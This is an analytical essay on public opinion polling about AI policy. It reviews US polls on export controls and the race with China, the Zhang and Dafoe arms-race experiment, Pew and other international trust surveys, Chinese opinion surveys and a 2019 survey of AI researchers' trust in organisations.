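The institute's questions on banning model exports and limiting the sharing of AI technology included arguments from both sides. In June 2026, for example, respondents read that restrictions could hurt American companies and push other countries to develop their own AI industries, and only 16% were opposed. The questions on the three bills described what each bill would do without mentioning any objection, which made the bills easier to support. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New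 AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) presents the results as broad support for "smart export controls", but 21–24% of respondents were unsure about each bill, and few people can have known the details.

The same survey asked whether policy on advanced chips should prioritize helping American companies sell more technology or restricting sales "when needed to protect U.S. national security". Respondents favored restrictions by 64% to 25%. "When needed" could mean rarely or always, so people who want to block only a handful of sales could choose the same answer as people who want to block them all.

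Support for limiting Chinese companies' use of American cloud computing seems less stable. In September 2023, 73% supported it and 9% opposed it, compared with 61% and 10% in the May survey. Opposition barely changed, so most of the lost support shifted to "don't know". Respondents in May were warned that a ban could speed up China's own chip manufacturing, which may have made some hesitate. The two samples may also have differed, since YouGov conducted only the earlier poll.

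The pollsters didn't ask what people would want if export limits failed. If China caught up anyway, some people who had supported the limits to keep it behind might want faster AI development in the US, while others might still prefer caution. These polls can't distinguish between the two groups.

An agreement could also slow both countries. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked about sharing safety standards with other countries, and told respondents that critics feared foreign influence over American companies and slower progress while China continued without restrictions. Respondents supported sharing standards by 55% to 26%, and Republicans by a narrower 49% to 33%. Support for various forms of federal oversight was higher in the same survey, at 59–78%.

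Republicans support international rules much more when the rules are American. In the poll about the MATCH Act, 77% of them wanted companies in allied countries to follow the same limits as American companies. In ARI's poll, 77% of Republican voters also supported Trump negotiating an agreement with China on AI. But in that question, Trump could "force them to agree to American rules" and America would set the global standard, so the agreement involved no American concessions. The question also assumed that China would keep its word, and 74% of respondents in the America's New Majority Project poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to do that.

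## Do arguments about an AI race change people's answers?

American politicians use the race with China as an argument against regulation. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Comparing separate polls can't show whether such arguments persuade voters, because the polls differ in too many other ways.

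A survey experiment avoids this problem. The pollster randomly splits one sample into groups, gives each group a different text, and then asks everyone the same question. Because the split is random, the groups start out much the same in age, party, fear of China and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance would likely produce, the text is almost certainly the cause. Correlations, such as the one between worry about China and a preference for the American government, are weaker evidence of cause.

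In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) defends this method against the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who had found widespread opposition to weapons that select targets by themselves. In his experiment, support rose among people who read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops. Horowitz also said that people's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Carpenter objected that such prompts are the wrong way to measure the public's conscience. Both have a point, since unprompted answers show what people think now, while experiments show how a political campaign might change their views.

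### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey included what appears to be the only large randomised test of AI-race arguments on the American public. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the results.

All 2,000 respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. The United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. About a quarter of respondents, the control group, read nothing more. Each of the others also read one of three short articles, which GovAI's *Appendix B* reproduces:

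- The "stay ahead" article reported that some military and technology leaders wanted much more government investment in AI. It quoted a leaked memo comparing China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- The "war risk" article warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they couldn't fully understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a possible result. It quoted Elon Musk's warning that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
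- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning about accidents but quoted Stephen Hawking, who feared AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and also thought researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

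| Article | People | Agree: invest | Disagree: invest | Agree: cooperate | Disagree: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The articles changed people's answers very little, with one exception. GovAI reports that the war-risk article lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, but the share who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%. The 27% matches the fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). On a scale from 1 to 5, the same answers would average 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of under 5%. The clearest change was a six-point rise in disagreement.

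The effect may be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published tables, a gap this large would appear by chance in one or two comparisons out of 100. But with three articles and two statements there were six comparisons, so the probability of at least one such gap arising by chance was up to about 10%.

The common-humanity article adds to the doubt because it contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, yet its readers supported military investment as much as the control group did. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war was what worried people, or perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending reassured them. The difference could also be due to chance.

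The experiment can't show that the argument for staying ahead of China is ineffective, because even the control group had just read about an arms race with China. Zhang and Dafoe tested what a further argument adds once people already have the race in mind. If merely mentioning the race makes people keener on military investment, it would have affected all four groups equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

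The answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. If people had treated investment and cooperation as opposites, the figure would have been close to −1. Knowing that someone wanted to cooperate with China therefore said almost nothing about whether they also wanted to invest more in military AI. (GovAI also says that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured investment, which is hard to square with this, since about 48% of the whole sample did.)

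Among readers of the war-risk article, the Centre for the Governance of AI found a correlation of −0.12 between support for arming against China and support for negotiating with it. The Centre takes this as a sign that these readers were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. But the correlation is very weak, and chance could easily explain the difference from the control group's −0.06. Most people apparently saw no contradiction between the two policies, and governments have often pursued both.

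### Asking the same people twice

Opinion shifted much more in the conservative poll, where support for limits fell after respondents considered a Chinese lead. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates interviewed 2,000 registered voters online on 11–14 May 2024 for America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). Respondents first chose between policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" and policies that limit its development.

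The firm then asked two questions about China. In the first, it told respondents that slowing down could lead to China and its Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI, and asked whether Chinese leadership or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. In response, 43% chose Chinese leadership and 36% chose rapid American development. In the second, it asked how much respondents trusted the party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. The firm then repeated the original question.

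| Group | Fastest development, before | After | Limits, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 33% | 66% | 50% |
| Democrats | 24% | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| Republicans | 19% | 35% | 66% | 50% |
| Gen Z | 34% | 35% | 55% | 53% |
| Millennials | 25% | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| Gen X | 16% | 36% | 65% | 46% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% | 73% | 52% |

Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points, and Democrats moved nearly as much as Republicans. The shift varied far more by age than by party. Gen Z hardly moved, while support for speed more than doubled among Gen X and older voters. Only 23% of Gen Z considered a Chinese lead the greater danger, which may be why the questions had little effect on them. The Gen Z sample is small, but the pattern fits the Fox News polls, in which older voters leaned more towards speed when the question mentioned China.

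The shift is too large to be sampling error, especially as the same people answered both times. Its cause is less certain, because there was no control group to show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Some people answer carelessly and choose differently the second time. Others guess which answer the pollster wants, and adding "Now" to the start of the repeated question suggests fairly strongly that the previous questions should have made a difference. People also like to appear consistent, which creates a bias in the opposite direction, because they may stick to their first answer even when they have begun to doubt it.

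Even if the China questions did cause the shift, we can't tell which of them mattered. Distrust of the Communist Party could have persuaded people that American limits were pointless, whatever they thought of the danger. Respondents also heard only one side, and a question about losing control of AI, placed in the same position, might have moved them back.

The firm could have improved the design at no extra cost by asking half of the sample about China first and the other half about limits first, then comparing the two halves' answers on limits. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference between 19% and 33% would have been about 4 points.

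Some studies don't ask people's views beforehand. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. People are poor judges of how much their own opinions have changed, and someone who has just read a warning will find it awkward to say it made no difference.

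The 2018 and 2024 studies made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. America's New Majority Project compared answers before and after it mentioned China, a comparison that Zhang and Dafoe's design did not include. It also asked about the speed of AI development in general, while Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending. It is quite possible that mentioning the race changes people's answers a lot and that elaborating on it changes them very little.

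### What can 40 people show?

Three small online experiments have tested more dramatic arguments. In one, 42 people from a Telegram channel linked to a forum about AI and rationality estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next century. About half of them first imagined being president during a crisis in which China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China was about to give it control of the military, and advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike.

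Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorised the strike. Scenario readers also rated cooperation as more likely than the control group did, by 5 to 9 percentage points on each question. For example, they put the chance of a mutual pause in AI development at 19%, compared with 13%. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time if the scenario had no effect. These answers were forecasts, so they don't show whether reading the scenario made people want cooperation more.

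The other two experiments measured Americans' attitudes. In one, 39 people said whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, then answered further questions until most concluded that nobody should have it. In the other, 40 people faced a crisis similar to the one in the Telegram study. Neither experiment changed attitudes to cooperation by a statistically significant amount. In the crisis, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, yet the two groups' views on cooperation were statistically indistinguishable.

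These are pilots, and with so few people a null result means little. Researchers usually want at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect. For two groups of $n$ people each, with opinion evenly split, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}.$$

With 20 people in each group, the smallest effect the pilots could reliably detect was 44 percentage points. Almost no short text changes opinion that much, so the pilots would have missed any effect of realistic size. With 500 in each group, as in 2018, the smallest detectable effect is about 9 points, so Zhang and Dafoe could have missed modest effects too.

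In the American pilots, average agreement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI was already above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Preference for a joint international project over a competitive race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. Arguments for cooperation can't raise such scores much. A better test would start with a harder question, such as whether the United States should share its most advanced models with the joint project.

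### Newer experiments

Larger recent experiments have tested closely related questions, but not this one directly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare policies with randomly varied features so that researchers can isolate how much each feature adds to support. Across seven countries, including the United States and China, people preferred safety to innovation and international to national regulation, whatever the AI was used for. This is stronger evidence than a simple rating, but the reported features don't include a rival taking the lead.

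Two studies tested rivalry more directly, though neither measured views on who should develop AI. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) randomly reminded Chinese internet users of either the competition with the United States in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their personal data with private companies and more likely to see data as a key input for Chinese companies' competitiveness in AI. The effect was stronger among men and people with a college education, and Lee and colleagues think nationalism is probably the reason.

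In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) found that messages about a technological threat from abroad significantly reduced positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. In another experiment, Cheng described the same model as domestic, as a rival power's, or as the work of an international open-source community. Results across the project indicate that people judge AI by where it comes from as well as by what it can do.

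The data-sharing result is more relevant to regulation, because privacy is one of the things safety rules are supposed to protect, and people gave up some of it after being reminded of the race. Americans might react differently, since they have a different relationship with their government and technology companies.

### How long do the effects last?

Zhang and Dafoe measured people's opinions minutes after they read the articles, and America's New Majority Project asked its question again in the same interview, so neither result shows what people would have said a week later.

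Research on other kinds of persuasion suggests that some effects last. GovAI recommended testing longer messages, such as newspaper opinion pieces, and cited work by Coppock and colleagues on their long-lasting effects. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Bailey and Torres call the effects found in this line of research "durable". Unlike a paragraph in a survey, however, a chatbot can answer each person's objections.

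Outside a survey, people also hear counterarguments. A voter who hears that regulation will let China take the lead may hear the next day that racing could start a war. The two arguments could cancel out, or the voter could side with the party they already support. Horowitz notes that when people know little about a subject, their answers may not reflect settled opinions, which makes those answers easy to change in either direction. That described most Americans' views of AI better in 2018 than it does now. People who have since formed firmer views may be harder to persuade, but those who are persuaded may also be slower to change back.

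## Which countries do people outside the United States trust?

Outside the United States, pollsters have mostly asked people whom they trust to regulate AI, rather than who should develop it first. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the broadest such survey. Pew Research Center interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. It asked how much they trusted the European Union (EU), China, the United States and their own country to regulate AI effectively.

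| Regulator | A lot of or some trust | Not much or none | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

Each figure is the median, or middle value, of the 25 countries' results. India therefore counts no more than Greece, and the 27% for China isn't the share of the world's people who trust it.

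People may trust a country to regulate AI without wanting it to build AGI first. The EU does well on this question although none of the leading developers is based there. Some people may trust it for that reason, since a regulator can be stricter when it has no leading domestic company to protect. Because the question asks about regulating AI "effectively," someone who dislikes the Chinese government could still express trust in it if they believe it keeps its technology companies under control.

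### From India to Greece

The medians hide very large differences between countries. These are the percentages with at least some trust in each regulator, for 14 of the 25:

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Israel | 72 | 54 | 70 | 22 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
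| Turkey | 60 | 36 | 23 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |

Trust in China ranged from 7% in Japan to 79% in Nigeria, and trust in the United States ranged from 21% in France to 79% in Nigeria. Nigerians trusted all three foreign regulators more than people in any other country surveyed did, and much more than they trusted their own government. Greeks also trusted every foreign regulator more than their own, though far less than Nigerians did.

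The EU did well partly because nine of the 25 countries surveyed are members. Without those nine and the United States, the medians are 53% for the EU, 41% for the United States and 32% for China. But in eight of the remaining 15 countries, more people trusted the United States than the EU, although some of the gaps are only a few points and the majority could easily have gone the other way. The EU has the higher median because trust in it is rarely very low, whereas opinion of the United States ranges from deep distrust in Turkey and Mexico to strong trust in Israel and Nigeria. The common summary that the world trusts the EU more than the United States is therefore true of the medians but doubtful for most countries outside the EU.

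People's trust in a country or the EU to regulate AI seems to depend largely on their general opinion of it. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, the figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. Few respondents had probably compared the AI laws of the EU, the United States and China, and a question about any other new technology might have produced a similar ranking.

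In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States more than people on the left did. The gap was largest in Australia (53% to 15%). Turkey was the exception, with 16% on the right and 30% on the left trusting the United States. People on the right trusted the EU less. For example, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans.

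Trust in China varies more by age than trust in the EU or the United States does. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), in 19 countries adults under 35 trusted China more than people aged 50 and over did. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trusted China, compared with 21% of the older group. Part of the difference is because older people in several countries were less sure of their views, but younger people also tend to view China more favourably in general.

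### Did China overtake the United States in 2026?

A year later the order had apparently reversed. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) gives medians of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, from interviews with 13,696 adults between February and May 2026. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The United States was the most trusted only in the Philippines.

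However, these 12 countries are not the ones Pew surveyed in 2025, so the two sets of medians don't show a trend. Most of the 12 are middle-income countries, where people tend to like China more than people in high-income countries do. A fairer comparison uses only the nine middle-income countries from 2025 (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey). Their medians were 50% for the United States, 42% for the EU and 39% for China.

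On that basis, China's figure rose by only 4 points instead of 16, so the choice of countries probably explains most of the apparent rise. The United States, however, looks 15 points worse. The choice of countries could explain this too, since Pakistanis and Palestinians may have reasons to distrust Washington that Kenyans and Indians don't share. But Pew Research Center (2026) provides some independent evidence of a real decline. It found that people in 25 countries now saw China more positively than the United States, mainly because opinions of the United States had worsened. If trust to regulate AI follows general reputation as closely as it did in 2025, trust in the United States has probably fallen as well.

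### Seen as ahead, but not trusted

People can see one country as the leader in AI but trust a very different one to develop it, as Public First's June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people shows. In 11 of the 15 countries polled, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States. Americans put their own country ahead by about two to one.

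Wilkins reports that more people chose China than the United States in Britain (44% to 26%), Canada and France (both 40% to 27%), and Mexico (49% to 36%). China's share was below half in all four countries, although The Next Web wrote that a "clear majority" in each of the 11 countries saw China ahead.

Public First found a quite different ranking when it asked whose models people trusted. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American models just behind. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust.

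Japan's place is the oddest part of this result. None of the companies usually described as leading the race is Japanese, and few respondents in Brazil or Poland can have used Japanese chatbots much. They were presumably thinking of Japan's reputation for reliable cars and electronics, or simply of a rich country that doesn't frighten them. The first preference, for "our" models, has a similar weakness. The 15 countries listed in Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* include Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, where most people who use a chatbot probably use a foreign one. Respondents there who say they trust "our" models may therefore be expressing a wish that their country had some.

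Combining Public First's results with Pew's from the year before gives four countries in which one can compare the perceived leader with the more trusted regulator:

| Country | China is ahead (2026) | United States is ahead (2026) | Trust China to regulate (2025) | Trust the United States to regulate (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% | 24% | 37% |
| Canada | 40% | 27% | 17% | 33% |
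| France | 40% | 27% | 17% | 21% |
| Mexico | 49% | 36% | 38% | 24% |

In Britain, Canada and France, more people think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is, but more trust the United States, although in France hardly anyone trusts either. In Mexico, the same country leads on both measures. The polls were taken a year apart using different methods, and opinion of the United States has worsened in the meantime, so the trust figures may overstate current trust in it.

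The Next Web reports that 19% of non-Americans said they did not trust an American model, but most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. However, the chatbots people use every day are poor evidence of whom they would want to build a superintelligence.

### Which side would Europeans take?

IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025) told people in ten European countries that the United States and China were competing for economic and technological dominance, then asked which one Europe should side with. The United States led by 71% to 29%, compared with 86% to 14% two years earlier.

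| Country | Side with the United States, 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 94% | 72% |
| Poland | 91% | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 79% |
| Netherlands | 88% | 73% |
| Sweden | 86% | 76% |
| France | 85% | 69% |
| Germany | 84% | 72% |
| Romania | 84% | 78% |
| Spain | 80% | 47% |
| Italy | 68% | 65% |

Support for the United States fell in every country. It fell by 33 points in Spain, where a narrow majority now preferred China. Young people were again more open to China, with 40% of those aged 18 to 24 preferring it.

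Respondents had to choose between two countries and could not say "neither", which makes these preferences look firmer than they are. In Pew's survey, 34% of Spaniards trusted the United States to regulate AI and 31% trusted China, while 61% trusted the EU. Most of the Spaniards who sided with China in one poll or with the United States in the other might have preferred a European option if offered one. The question was also about dominance in technology and the economy generally, so a Spaniard could have answered it with tariffs or electric cars in mind.

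Other answers in the IE University survey suggest that Europeans would rather be independent than rely on a different foreign power. Almost three in four wanted sensitive data stored only on European servers. About 70% supported Europe-wide limits on exporting sensitive technologies such as chips and AI to "rival countries", and even in Spain and Italy more than 60% did. Respondents decided for themselves which countries were rivals.

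Europeans seemed much less willing to spend public money on competing in AI. Only 29% wanted Europe to invest more in AI to stay competitive, while 71% preferred to keep public spending on priorities such as education and healthcare. Few technologies would be chosen over healthcare in a question worded that way. Still, only 22% called competitiveness Europe's most important technological goal, behind security (42%) and inclusion (36%). Many Europeans apparently trust the EU to control AI but aren't very interested in having Europe build the most powerful version.

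### Governments, companies or international bodies?

People may care as much about what kind of institution is in charge as about which country is. In December 2025, the seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* tested this by asking people to compare regulatory plans. The plans were either national or international, and put either governments or technology firms in charge.

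| Country | Government or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Government | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |
| China | Government | National |

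The overall preference for international regulation therefore comes from the five countries least likely to build AGI first. People in the two leading AI powers don't share it, perhaps because they would have more to give up. The preference was also small. Across all seven countries, making a plan international instead of national changed how often people chose it by about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 points for putting safety ahead of innovation.

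In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, more than anywhere else, but in this experiment they were as happy with self-regulation by firms as with government control. Trust in one institution evidently doesn't imply distrust of another. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, which is easier to understand because only 36% trusted their government to regulate AI.

Regulating AI internationally is also different from building AGI through an international project, which a few specialists have proposed. All these answers are also limited by how much people know about AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a global study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66% of people regularly chose to use AI, but about half didn't feel they understood it or knew when and how it was being used.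 When people don't know what AI developers do, a question about institutions mostly measures how they feel about universities, companies and the state. This fits the regional pattern in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the Melbourne study and several others. People in Southeast Asia consistently trusted their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical of theirs.

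### What do people in China think?

Both Pew surveys and Public First's left out China, although it is one of the two countries most likely to build AGI first. In an early study, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities, over three days in April 2024.

About 61% of the students disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 26% agreed and 14% were neutral or uncertain. Most of those who disagreed probably meant that safe AI requires cooperation, but a student who thought AI would be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have had reason to disagree.

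They weren't especially worried, however. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% were worried that it could threaten the human race. Forty-three percent opposed a worldwide six-month pause in developing large AI systems, while 35% supported it. In an American poll on a similar question the year before, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

Students at two elite universities can't represent China's 1.4 billion people. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, reports a spring 2025 telephone poll of 1,002 adults from the general public. Asked about China's role in the world, 48% wanted shared leadership, 41% wanted China to be dominant and 11% wanted it to have no leadership role. Among people with at least a college degree, 57% wanted shared leadership and 35% wanted dominance, so students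 may well be more cooperative than the country as a whole.

The 7-point lead for shared leadership in the full sample could be due to chance. Weighting and sampling design made the poll only as precise as a random sample of about 570 people, which puts the margin of error on the gap between two answers to the same question close to 8 points. It is safer to say that the Chinese public was divided.

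Respondents were less divided about compromise, with about 77% agreeing that China should be more willing to settle global problems through the United Nations, even if it sometimes had to accept policies that weren't its first choice. But the UN is an easy case for China, which has a veto in the Security Council, and the poll didn't ask about AI. The conjoint experiment did ask about AI, and its 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

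For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025 and asked how threatening 17 dangers were to China. About 30% rated uncontrolled AGI or superintelligence a high or very high threat. It ranked 13th by average score, just above the situation on the Korean peninsula. Strategic competition with the United States ranked first, with 60% rating it a high or very high threat, and 44% gave the same rating to a technological blockade against China.

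Chinese respondents were about twice as likely to see rivalry with the United States as a serious threat as they were to see uncontrolled AI as one. In the same survey, 79% believed the core of American strategy was to contain China's development and rise. Someone who believed this and saw the rivalry as a serious threat would have an obvious reason to want China to build AGI first, or at least to keep the United States from building it alone.

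People in China are also more optimistic about AI than people in the United States. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave, September 2026) reports on a Gallup poll of 37 countries in which more than 90% of people in China thought AI would mostly improve daily life. In the United States, 36% saw it as mostly helpful. People who expect AI to improve their lives have less reason to slow it down, whoever is ahead.

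### How far can anyone trust polls in China?

Censorship affects a poll in at least two ways. People in a closed media environment hear some arguments constantly and others rarely, which shapes what they think. Fear of the authorities can also stop them from telling a pollster what they think. Only this fear makes their answers insincere, but outsiders can't easily tell the two effects apart.

Corvino and Li's survey had both problems. It was anonymous, but to collect a small payment the students had to submit their IDs for WeChat, an app people in China use for much of daily life. The strong support it found for regulation and for cooperation with the United States also matches what the Chinese government says it wants. Smeltz and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by asking about foreign policy and not domestic politics.

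Answers that do nothing to please the government deserve more weight. The 85% of students who agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI may have meant it, but it was also the safe thing to say. Corvino and Li point out that American polls had found between 55% and 82% support for broadly similar proposals, so the figure isn't implausible. The students also ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first among the risks of AI. They are unlikely to have chosen that answer to look loyal, since China has invested heavily in cameras and facial recognition.

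Divided answers are informative for a similar reason. A split of 48% to 41% on global leadership suggests that respondents did not feel there was one correct reply. Differences between groups should also be fairly reliable if self-censorship affects each group about equally. But if graduates are more careful than other people about what they say, caution could explain part of their stated preference for shared leadership.

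Experiments offer respondents more protection. In the conjoint study, they chose between plans that differed in several ways at once, so no single choice revealed what they thought of the state. A list experiment protects them further. Researchers might show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "It would be safer for an American company than a Chinese one to develop AGI first." Everyone reports only *how many* statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of the second group agreed with the sensitive statement, but the researchers can't tell which people did. This method needs a much larger sample than a direct question to be equally precise.

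None of these surveys asked Chinese respondents who should develop AGI first. Most would probably choose China, given their optimism about AI, their suspicion of American motives and their preference for national regulation. It is much less clear how many would prefer a Chinese company and how many the state, or whether the 48% who favour shared world leadership would also want to share control of AGI with the United States.

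## What do surveys of AI researchers and other specialists show?

AI researchers know far more than the public about what developers are building, and some of them could slow a project by refusing to work on it. Only one survey appears to have asked many of them which organisations they trust with advanced AI. It dates from autumn 2019, before Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek existed, so it is mainly of historical interest. Later surveys have covered related questions, such as whether the public should control privately built AGI. Several others have asked who *will* have the technology rather than who should.

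### Whom did researchers trust in 2019?

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers they emailed between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

For the trust question, respondents imagined an organisation "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" and rated how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) through 1 (not too much) and 2 (a fair amount) to 3 (a great deal). Each respondent rated five randomly chosen organisations. The table compares the average ratings with the American public's answers to similar questions in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey.

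| Organisation | All researchers | Researchers working in the US | American public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations (e.g. AAAI) | 2.12 | 2.09 | 1.35* |
| Intergovernmental research body (like CERN) | 2.08 | 1.96 | 1.42 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 1.91 | – |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.35* |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.06* |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.44 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
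| DeepMind | 1.37 | 1.37 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| Own government (researchers outside the US) | 1.33 | – | – |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| Own military (researchers outside the US) | 0.83 | – | – |
| Tencent | 0.69 | 0.85 | – |
| US military | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
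| Baidu | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |
| Chinese military | 0.38 | 0.30 | – |

(The public's figures are for confidence to develop AI, or to manage it where there is an asterisk. Only researchers in the United States or China rated those two countries' militaries.)

About 100 to 130 people rated most of the organisations, so the figures in the first column have a margin of error of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. The US and Chinese militaries had only 60 to 66 ratings each.

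Only scientific associations and a body like CERN averaged more than "a fair amount" of trust, and the EU fell just short. OpenAI was the most trusted company, but it averaged only halfway between "not too much" and "a fair amount". The survey took place six months after OpenAI announced it would stop being a pure non-profit.

Zhang and colleagues note that the most trusted organisations play a fairly small part in developing AI. That may be partly why they are trusted, since an organisation that has never run a big AI project has had little chance to disappoint people. Respondents may also have been rating themselves to some extent, because the questionnaire's example of a scientific association was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers. The list didn't include university researchers, whom the American public rated joint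 first on the same scale. Including them would probably have led to more self-rating, because 80% of the respondents worked in academia.

### The disagreement about the military

Researchers working in the United States gave the US military a score of 0.73, less than half the public's 1.56. One survey asked about "trust" and the other about "confidence", but that slight difference in wording can't explain a gap of 0.83 on a scale that spans three points.

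Self-selection is also an unlikely explanation. Suppose the 17% response rate applied to researchers in the United States too. For the whole group to match the public, the people who didn't respond would have needed to give the military an average of

$$\frac{1.56 - 0.17 \times 0.73}{0.83} \approx 1.73.$$

They would have had to trust the military more than the public did, while their colleagues who answered trusted it far less.

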